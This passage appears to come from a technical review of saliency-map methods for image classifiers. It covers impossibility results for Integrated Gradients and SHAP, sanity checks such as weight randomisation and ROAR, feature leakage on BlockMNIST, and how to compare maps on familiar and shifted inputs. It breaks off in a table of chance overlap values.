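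The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the values in a map add up to the difference between the network's score on the input and its score on a reference input, as they do in Integrated Gradients. (SHAP usually uses a set of reference inputs and takes their average score.) The second is linearity, which means that if one network's score is the sum of two other networks' scores, its map is the sum of their maps. People usually consider both properties advantages.

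### The core of the proof

One input value x is enough to show how the theorem works. Let the reference input be 0 and the input to explain be 1, and take two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75, and 3 − 2x after that

The second function, g, rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and falls back to 1 at x = 1. With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole change in score, which is 1 for both functions. Integrated Gradients computes this value by averaging slopes. The slope of g is 2 for the first three quarters of the way and −2 for the last quarter, which averages to 1.

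If x increases from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. A rule based on the attribution must make the same prediction for both functions, so if it predicts an increase, it is right for f and wrong for g. Randomizing the prediction doesn't help, because a rule that predicts an increase with probability p has success rates of p for f and 1 − p for g, which add up to 100%.

Two more functions show what this means for someone looking for a shortcut:

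| Score as x goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 (f) | 1 | Score rises |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 (g) | 1 | Score falls |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | Score falls |

A saliency map can assign a high attribution to a feature that doesn't affect the model's output near the given input, and zero to one that does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore include finding spurious features among the tasks their theorems cover.

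Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. If a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, both methods assign each pixel the change in its own function, so we can replace f with g at any pixel without altering the map.

The argument needs two assumptions, the first of which is that the class of possible functions includes both f and g. If we knew that the score was a straight line, an attribution of 1 would be enough to determine how the score changes with x. Neural networks can represent g exactly with just two ReLUs: g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75).

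The second assumption is that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. With a reference of 0.9 instead of 0, f gets an attribution of 0.1 and g gets −0.2, so their maps differ. A reference close to the input, or one that differs from it by exactly the change of interest, can therefore avoid the problem. But someone who has such a reference can run the network on it and compare the outputs without a map.

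The failure also occurs with less unusual functions than g, such as the parabola x − x². With a reference of 0, its attribution is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but its score falls as x increases beyond 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP were often little better than guessing at inferring how a network behaves near individual inputs. This result matters more for everyday use than the theorem does, because nobody designed these networks to make the methods fail. The tests did not measure accuracy on a new dataset.

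### Small changes and large ones

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. At x = 1 it is 1 for f and −2 for g, so it gives the right answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds in general, as long as the change is small enough.

Distribution shifts are rarely small. Suppose the shifted input is x = 0, as when a bright patch disappears from the picture. Extending the slope of −2 to that point predicts that g will rise by 2, but it falls by 1. Integrated Gradients gets this case right because its attribution of 1 is the exact difference in g between the input and the reference, x = 0. If the shifted input is x = 0.5 instead, g stays at 1, a result that neither map predicts.

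With one input feature, the gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change, and Integrated Gradients describes the effect of moving all the way to the reference. Most shifts are between these two in size or move the input in another direction. With several features, Integrated Gradients no longer gives the exact effect of moving one feature to its reference value, because it divides the total change in output among features that may interact, as the object and the tag did.

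### Adding the same function to every logit

Gradients have a separate problem when the target score is a logit, as it usually is. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, adding any function h(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of h.

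Suppose a two-class network gives an image logits of 3 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 88%. Now suppose we add 10c to both logits, where c is the brightness of one corner pixel. If c is 0.5, the logits become 8 and 6, and the probability is still 88%. The same holds at any brightness, so the added term never changes a prediction. But it raises the slope of each logit with respect to c by 10, so the corner will probably be the brightest spot on the saliency map. Integrated Gradients with a black reference also gives the corner an extra 5.

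*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. After a change of this kind, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the image, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same as before.

The term h cancels if we explain a probability or the difference between two logits, but this doesn't make the gradient reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the training loss, which is computed from the probabilities. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

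Nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to add a bright corner to every logit. The argument shows only that the training loss doesn't rule this out, so something other than the loss must keep logit gradients sensible.

### Directions that the training data don't cover

Training also leaves gradients undetermined in a way that affects probabilities as well as logits. Suppose two pixels, a and b, are equally bright in every training image. Four networks compute the scores a, b, (a + b)/2 and 6a − 5b. They agree on every training image and on every test image from the same source, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (6, −5). On a shifted image where a is 1 and b is 0, their scores are 1, 0, 0.5 and 6.

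Real images have many relationships of this sort because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how many independent directions are needed to account for 90% of the variation in two datasets. They found that 98 directions were enough for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, and 86 were enough for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values each.

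They also explain what happens to a network in the remaining directions. Each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by adding or subtracting multiples of training images. If no training image has any component in some direction, the weights in that direction never move from their random starting values. For a network with two layers, of which only the first is trained, they prove that with high probability the part of the gradient in such directions has a length of at least

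√( (k/m) · (ℓ/d) / 2 )

where k/m is the share of first-layer units that are active and ℓ/d is the share of directions that the data don't cover. If half of the units are active and nearly all directions are uncovered, this is about 0.5. More training doesn't reduce it. Part of such a network's gradient map is therefore a record of the random numbers it started with.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. Melamed and colleagues also find that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, weaken the effect.

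Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) give the general argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, for data that lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training fixes how the classifier behaves along the surface but leaves the gradient at right angles to it undetermined, and most directions are at right angles to the surface. The natural remedy is to project the map onto the surface, keeping only the part that points along directions in which the data vary. Anders and colleagues found that the projected maps were less noisy.

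In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the gradient lies along the data surface. They used artificial digits generated from ten underlying variables, so they knew the surface exactly. The part of the gradient along the surface averaged 0.31 of the gradient's full length, compared with about 0.1 for a random map. Because squared lengths add up, a map with a fraction of 0.31 has roughly 90% of its squared length pointing off the surface. The fraction along the surface rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

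High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's gradient follows the surface on which the data lie. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem where a network makes no errors, yet its gradient is at right angles to that surface for almost half of the data.

They conclude that the part of a map pointing off the surface doesn't count as an explanation, even if it is important to the network. This is reasonable for explaining a familiar image to a person, but discarding that part would lose information that helps predict what happens under a shift, as the two pixels show.

 

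If we project the four gradients onto the one direction in which the training images vary, all four maps become (0.5, 0.5), even though the networks' scores on the shifted image range from 0 to 6. The unprojected gradient (6, −5) is arbitrary as far as the training data are concerned, but it correctly describes how that network will respond once a and b differ.

The shift determines which of the uncovered directions matter. A difference between a and b matters if a new scanner produces it, whereas the network's response to a pattern of noise that no real camera could produce is harmless, however bright it looks on the map. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models whose gradients are at right angles, to find different solutions that fit the same data. It has to exclude differences that point off the surface because these don't affect predictions on natural images. It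 estimates the surface from unlabelled examples, which ideally include the kind of shifted data expected later. The same idea could help with saliency maps. Someone with a few unlabelled images from the new source could keep the directions in which either the old or the new images vary, and discard the rest.

Correlated features also make maps unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from another by a linear formula, no ranking of features for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. (Complete here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, not that attributions add up.) In the two-pixel example, one training run might produce the network that uses a and the next the network that uses b, so a faithful map has to change between runs. That is inconvenient for anyone who wants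 one answer about the data, but it is the right result for someone deciding whether to deploy one of the two networks, because they would behave differently after a shift.

### Are trained networks better behaved?

Most of these results show that bad cases exist within a large class of functions. A defender of saliency maps can reply that training doesn't pick functions from that class at random, and that bad cases may be much rarer among the networks people use.

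Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how well-behaved a function has to be for local explanations of it to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone leaves possible. This is a weak requirement, since learning something about a tiny neighbourhood of the input is enough. Gradients still fail to meet it for differentiable functions in general, even when the functions' steepness is limited. A small change to the function near the input can give it any permitted slope there without changing its predictions on a sample of other inputs.

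Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at the input is 0.5 and can change by at most 10 for each unit of distance. Brightening the pixel by less than 0.1 is then certain to raise the score, but the gradient guarantees nothing about larger changes, such as a shift that brightens the pixel by 0.4. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, but Günther and colleagues show that it is enough for the gradient to be stable around the input.

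Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative when the depth is limited. SHAP can also fail for simple functions if the data cover few directions, because it mixes feature values from different inputs and so depends on the model's output for combinations that never occur in the data. They consider only tabular data and leave images to future work.

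Even for very simple functions, a score may not measure what the reader wants to know. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features above two, there is a function for which SHAP gives a nonzero score to an irrelevant feature, meaning one that belongs to no minimal set of features that settles the prediction. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat. When there is smoke but no heat, smoke alone settles the outcome, so heat is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives smoke 3/8 and heat −1/8. The score for heat is misleading as an account of why the alarm sounded, but it is a useful hint to someone worried about other conditions, because heat alone would also set off the alarm.

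Evidence from trained models is mixed. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are evidence against the idea that training avoids the bad cases. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) also provides evidence against it. The paper studied explanations for people refused credit by a model built from decision trees. SHAP highlighted the share of available credit in use in 32.3% of explanations, but changing that feature alone could have led to approval in only 10.7% of those cases. For monthly income, the figures were 48.1% and 20.6%. This test is harder than checking whether the score would change at all, because the applicant must be able to make the change and it must be large enough to reverse the decision.

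Still, the gradients of trained image networks are far from random. The fraction of 0.31 that Bordt and colleagues measured is about three times what chance would give. It rose to 0.68 with adversarial training, which trains a network on images slightly altered to mislead it. Some training methods therefore produce gradients that fit the data better, but this measure can't show that a map fits the network.

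Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why gradients are so orderly even though the training loss barely constrains them. They hypothesized that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, along with variants that strengthened or weakened the hidden model. To test the saliency maps, they replaced the pixels ranked least important and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Strengthening the hidden model improved the maps and weakening it made them worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

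A second test used the gradients of all these networks to rank pixels for the standard network alone. The strengthened variant's gradients identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A map that looks orderly and accurate may therefore owe much of its quality to what the images have in common and little to the network being checked.

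## How to check that a map reflects the trained network

An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no neural network or training data, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. A map that outlines a bird can therefore seem to explain how a network recognised the bird, even if the same outline would appear for any network. The paper proposed two tests for this problem, both of which compare the trained network's map with the map of a network that has learned nothing general about the task. A method fails if the two maps are too alike.

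### Randomising the weights

The weight test starts from the trained network's map for one image and one class. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester then repeats this one layer at a time, moving down until no trained weights remain, and measures at each step how similar the new map is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained gave similar results.

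The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird's outline stayed visible in their maps after several randomization steps. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but when the signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

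For example, suppose a white digit covers 200 of an image's 1,000 pixels, and the background pixels have the value 0. Gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Now take two networks whose gradients are unrelated random numbers. If we ignore the signs of the scores, the two maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both rank the digit's 200 pixels above the 800 background pixels. If we keep the signs, about half of the digit's pixels, a different set for each network, score below the background, and the expected correlation is zero.

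Convolution can put outlines into the plain gradient too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge their states differ, so the gradient traces the edge even if the network is untrained.

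### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, the tester trains a second network of the same design on the same images, but with the labels shuffled at random. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got more than 95% of the training images right, which was possible only by memorising. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain the relationship between images and labels. In Adebayo and colleagues' example, an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans can't explain the link between a scan and its real diagnosis.

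Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs. The digit remained easy to see in their maps, so a viewer could have taken them for legitimate explanations.

### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

These results led many people to distrust Guided Backpropagation, and critics have since asked how much the method is responsible for them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the results to the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds mainly to the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps will be alike even if the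 method works perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of each image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair "espresso". A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network highlighted both pictures. In another task, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name.

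The evidence consists only of example maps, but they are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The espresso task also resembles the search for a shortcut, in which someone wants to know which of two things in an image the network uses. Running the test on one's own network and images makes more sense than relying on the 2018 results.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different problem, which is that noise does very well on the test. SSIM includes the factor

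(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies within a small window, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, σ_AB is about zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason they pass so easily. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-scoring regions and recorded how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did clearly better than the gradient.

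The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and a pixel that has no effect on those layers can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomised. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If new random weights give the stronger group a positive total effect on the next unit, the weaker group's effect will be larger only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers preserve even more of the original signal. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have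 changed.

This argument can't justify a map that stays the same when every layer has random weights, though Yona and Greenfeld's argument might. Binder and colleagues accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the map at all, but reject using it to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests and recent results

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two repairs. One averages over several noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The other replaces the similarity measure with the increase in the map's complexity after all the weights are randomized. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original test.

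Most recent papers still use the original procedure but choose the similarity measure more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as only a complementary diagnostic. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a transformer's maps before and after randomisation were more similar by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation.

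*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a more extreme case, comparing maps from a vision transformer before and after randomising all its weights. For one kind of map, which the model produces as part of its own design, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.963. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, and the maps' rank correlation was negative. The cosine similarity was high because the maps are smooth and never negative. Two unrelated maps whose scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

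*FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map as more layers became random:

| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
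| Also blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because simple image structure determines much of its map. The last row only weakly supports this, since SmoothGrad's 0.26 isn't far above Grad-CAM's 0.18. The higher values, 0.75 and 0.81, come from a point when most of the network was still trained, and Binder and colleagues' argument predicts some similarity there even for a faithful map.

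### Adding a constant that the network cancels

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, call this input invariance and test it with two networks that do exactly the same thing. The first receives images of digits with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. An adjustment to the constants in its first layer cancels the subtraction:

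b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Here w is a unit's weights, m is what was added to the image (−1 for every pixel), and b₁ and b₂ are the unit's constants before and after the change. Every unit then has the same activity in both networks, so the networks make the same predictions.

For example, a unit with one input has a weight of 2 in both networks. In the first network, a white pixel has the value 1 and the unit's constant is 0, so the unit computes 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. In the second, a white pixel has the value 0 and the constant is 2, so the unit computes 2 × 0 + 2 = 2. The gradient is 2 in both networks. However, gradient times input gives the white pixel 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, while it gives a black pixel 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The credit moves from the digit to the background, although both networks respond to the pixels in the same way.

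Kindermans and colleagues found this on real digits. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated Gradients passed if the reference input represented black in each coding and failed if it was always zero. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it smoothed.

They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and cancelled it inside the network too. The checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every reference they tried. This is only a limited criticism of the method, because the references were plain images without the pattern. Adding the checkerboard to the reference as well would leave the difference between image and reference, and therefore the map, unchanged. In practice, it is better to put the reference through the same preprocessing as the images, and to avoid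 comparing gradient-times-input maps from networks that code their pixels differently.

People can also alter saliency maps deliberately while leaving a network's outputs the same.

### Removing pixels and retraining

None of these tests shows whether the highlighted pixels matter. One can blank them and see whether accuracy falls, but a photograph full of blanked pixels is a shifted input, and the network may fail only because it was not trained on such images. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR; Hooker et al., 2019) avoids this problem by blanking pixels in both the training and the test images and training a new network on the altered training images. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better in ROAR than a random ranking of pixels.

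Shah and colleagues developed a version called DiffROAR, which compares the two ends of the ranking. They keep only the top k% of pixels in each image, train a new network and record its accuracy on test images treated the same way. They repeat this with only the bottom k%, and subtract:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If a network reaches 70% accuracy on the top tenth of pixels and 50% on the bottom tenth, the score is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

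For small fully connected networks, gradients scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and about zero on pictures of clothing. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero at every percentage of pixels, and their scores were higher when training used larger perturbations. Adversarial training also raised the scores of other designs. With 20% of the pixels, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception V3 and VGG11 scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

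A retrained network may not use the same features as the original. DiffROAR measures how well the pixels predict the label, which can differ from how much the original network relies on them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when features are redundant, and a shortcut is often redundant in the training data. Suppose every training image of some class has both an object and a tag, the network relies only on the tag, and the map correctly ranks the tag first. A new network trained on the top-ranked pixels learns the tag, and one trained on the bottom-ranked pixels learns the object. Both get everything right, so DiffROAR is zero even though the map is perfect.

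### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues made BlockMNIST, a dataset where this is clear. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes.

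The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were picking up features from other images, which they call feature leakage. For any given image, half of the dataset has the digit where that image has its null block. To test this, they trained new networks on images where the digit was always at the top, and the gradient then highlighted only the digit. If the networks had been responding to the lines in the null block, keeping the digit at the top would have made no difference.

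Leakage also occurs with methods other than the gradient. On the original dataset, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the sliding grey square all highlighted the null block. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) again found substantial leakage in Integrated Gradients maps of a BlockMNIST network with 99.17% accuracy.

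Whether this is an error depends on what the map is for. Drawing a digit's strokes in the null block could well change the score, so the gradient there reflects a real sensitivity, as it did for the missing tag in the object-and-tag network. Shah and colleagues agree that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but they warn that a viewer will take the bright null block to mean that the square and its lines mattered.

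### Why standard training causes leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. In the smallest case, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero, so the last five positions never carry any information.

A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

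The sum always equals the label. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every input, so the map marks all five positions where the signal could be without showing which one contains it.

The proof concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest gap possible for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues show that a network which sums the possible signal positions, as f does, is a max-margin classifier for this data. Summing is efficient because a single hidden unit can serve all five positions, whereas separate detectors would have to share the available weight. The theorem also covers larger blocks and a little noise. In such a summing network, the gradient has the same nonzero size in every block that can hold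 the signal and is zero in the blocks that never do.

The theorem guarantees only that one such classifier exists, and real networks have finite width and can have more than one hidden layer. But ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-number data, also put equal weight on all five positions. Melamed and colleagues showed that randomness left over from the starting weights can shape gradients in directions the data don't cover. Shah and colleagues also checked whether this randomness could explain the poor gradients on their four image datasets. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large, so the starting weights are unlikely to be the main cause.

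### What adversarial training changes

Adding up the positions works well until someone alters the input. Let x₁ be 1 and the other numbers 0, so that f is 1. If an attacker lowers each number by 0.3, the sum drops by 1.5 to −0.5 and the prediction flips. The changes are small, but they add up across positions that contain no signal.

Giving each position its own detector with a threshold prevents this:

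g(x) = Σᵢ [ ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1) ], for i from 1 to 5

For the original input, g is 2. After the attack, x₁ is 0.7 and contributes 1.1, while the other four are at −0.3 and contribute nothing because they are below the threshold, and the prediction doesn't change. The gradient of g is 3 for x₁ and zero for the others, so there is no leakage.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to networks of this form. They haven't proved it, but the weights of their trained networks fit the conjecture, and the maps of adversarially trained networks marked only the position with the signal. On BlockMNIST, these networks' gradients highlighted the digit and not the null block. The other saliency methods also stopped highlighting the null block, except for LRP on the ResNet.

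However, a cleaner map can miss a feature that the network responds to strongly. The gradient of g at x₂ was zero, but g falls from 2 to 0 when x₂ changes from 0 to −1. The gradient of f did mark x₂. If x₂ were where a tag might appear on images from a new hospital, only the leaky map would have contained a hint of the problem.

Training an adversarially robust copy of a standard network doesn't help to explain the original either. Even an excellent map of the copy describes only the copy, which can rely on different features. Replacing the original with the copy would avoid this problem, but Shah and colleagues' robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images.

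### When a map passes

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. They checked its Grad-CAM maps by running the weight randomisation test and removing highlighted regions, and concluded that these checks confirm that "predictions follow the signing hand". The network's accuracy was 96.4% on ordinary test images, 85.2% when they kept six of the 36 signers out of the training data, and 76.3% on another dataset without retraining.

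These results are compatible, because a map centred on the hand doesn't show whether the network responds to finger position or to skin tone and hand size, which vary from signer to signer. No test in this section can separate features that occupy the same pixels. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A map can depend on the learned weights and still be of little use for a particular task.

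A map that depends more on the learned weights also doesn't necessarily show that the network uses the right part of the image. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks on chest X-rays and pictures of pets. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights but didn't consistently improve their agreement with expert masks.

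If a map has passed the weight test and highlights a metal token on an X-ray, there is good reason to suspect that the network uses the token, and to check by editing the token out and running the network again. If the map does not highlight the token, the network may still use it, because the score may have levelled off, as it did for the object-and-tag network, or the network may respond only to a complete token. Maps that fail the weight test are a poor basis for comparing networks, such as those before and after an attempt to remove a shortcut, because the maps might have looked the same whether or not the attempt worked.

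## How to compare maps on familiar and shifted inputs

Saliency maps for familiar and shifted inputs nearly always differ. They may differ because a new picture contains different evidence to highlight, or because the predicted class changed and each map was computed for its own predicted class. The difference may also be noise. Or the network may respond differently to this kind of input, which is what someone worried about a shift wants to know. A comparison is useful only if it rules out the other explanations.

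### Separating the four causes

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 1 and the target score has a slope of 2 with respect to that brightness, so gradient times input gives the pixel 2. In a darker copy of the photograph, the pixel's brightness is 0.5. If the slope is still 2, the attribution falls to 1 only because the pixel is darker. If the slope has also dropped to 0.4, the attribution falls to 0.2, partly because the network is less sensitive to the pixel. Comparing the gradients distinguishes the two cases.

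A shift can also move objects within an image. Flipping a photograph puts the object on the other side, so the tester has to flip the second map back before comparing the two. Maps can be unstable even under this harmless change. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a stability score under flipping of 0.14 (higher is better) for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Training the network to produce consistent maps raised the score to 0.27.

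When each map explains the network's predicted class, a shift that changes the prediction also changes the score being explained, which is easy to miss. Idowu and Almasoud (2023), in *Uncertainty in AI*, tested a ResNet-50 on five pictures before and after applying a filter or a rotation. The network classified four of the originals correctly and none of the altered ones. It classified a filtered picture of a cat as a bucket, and they attributed this to its focus having shifted to only part of the cat's body. But the map for the original picture explains the "tabby cat" score, while the map for the filtered one explains the "bucket" score. Drawing the "tabby cat" map for both pictures would have better shown whether the filter had weakened the evidence for a cat.

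How much a saliency map changes when noise is added to the input depends heavily on the method and the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) added slight noise to images and scored how much the maps changed, so lower scores mean more stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, scored 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but this score means little because its maps were nearly flat and could hardly change.

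### Making a paired comparison

The simplest way to keep the content fixed is to pair each familiar image with a shifted version of itself. This might be a blurred copy, the same tissue slide rescanned on a different machine, or the same X-ray with a tag edited in. The tester then picks one class for each pair, such as the correct one, and uses the same method and settings to explain that class's score on both images.

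Probabilities make poor target scores here. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, write out the gradient of the probability pᵢ of class i:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∇zⱼ)

where zⱼ is the logit of class j. The formula subtracts an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the current probabilities. If blurring a photograph of a dog makes "wolf" the main rival instead of "fox", the map for the probability of "dog" changes even if every logit has the same gradient as before. A single logit, or the difference between two chosen logits, avoids this.

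Both maps should also use the same scale. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) used a shared scale for "school bus" maps of a bus and of an ambulance that the network does not classify as a school bus. This preserved the weaker response to the ambulance.

The reference input has to stay the same too. *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) defines an "attribution drift score" as the distance between two Integrated Gradients maps of the same image, one using a black reference and the other a blurred copy of the image. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure the effect of a shift in the data. Across the paper's networks, it had no correlation (r = 0.00) with the error rate under adversarial attack.

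The similarity scores need baselines for comparison. Suppose the maps of images and their blurred copies have an average IoU of 0.40. If maps of unrelated images average 0.15 and maps of images and copies with invisible noise average 0.80, the blur has removed much of the agreement but not all of it. If the invisible noise also lowers the IoU to 0.40, the blur has had no measurable effect of its own. It also helps to separate pairs where the prediction stayed the same from those where it changed, since a change in the map may be harmless if the prediction stays the same.

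### How much overlap chance produces

Two maps that have nothing to do with each other still overlap a little. If each highlighted region covers a fraction p of the image at random, a pixel lies in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected IoU is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of the image in each region | IoU by chance |
|---|---|
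| 5% | 0.03 |
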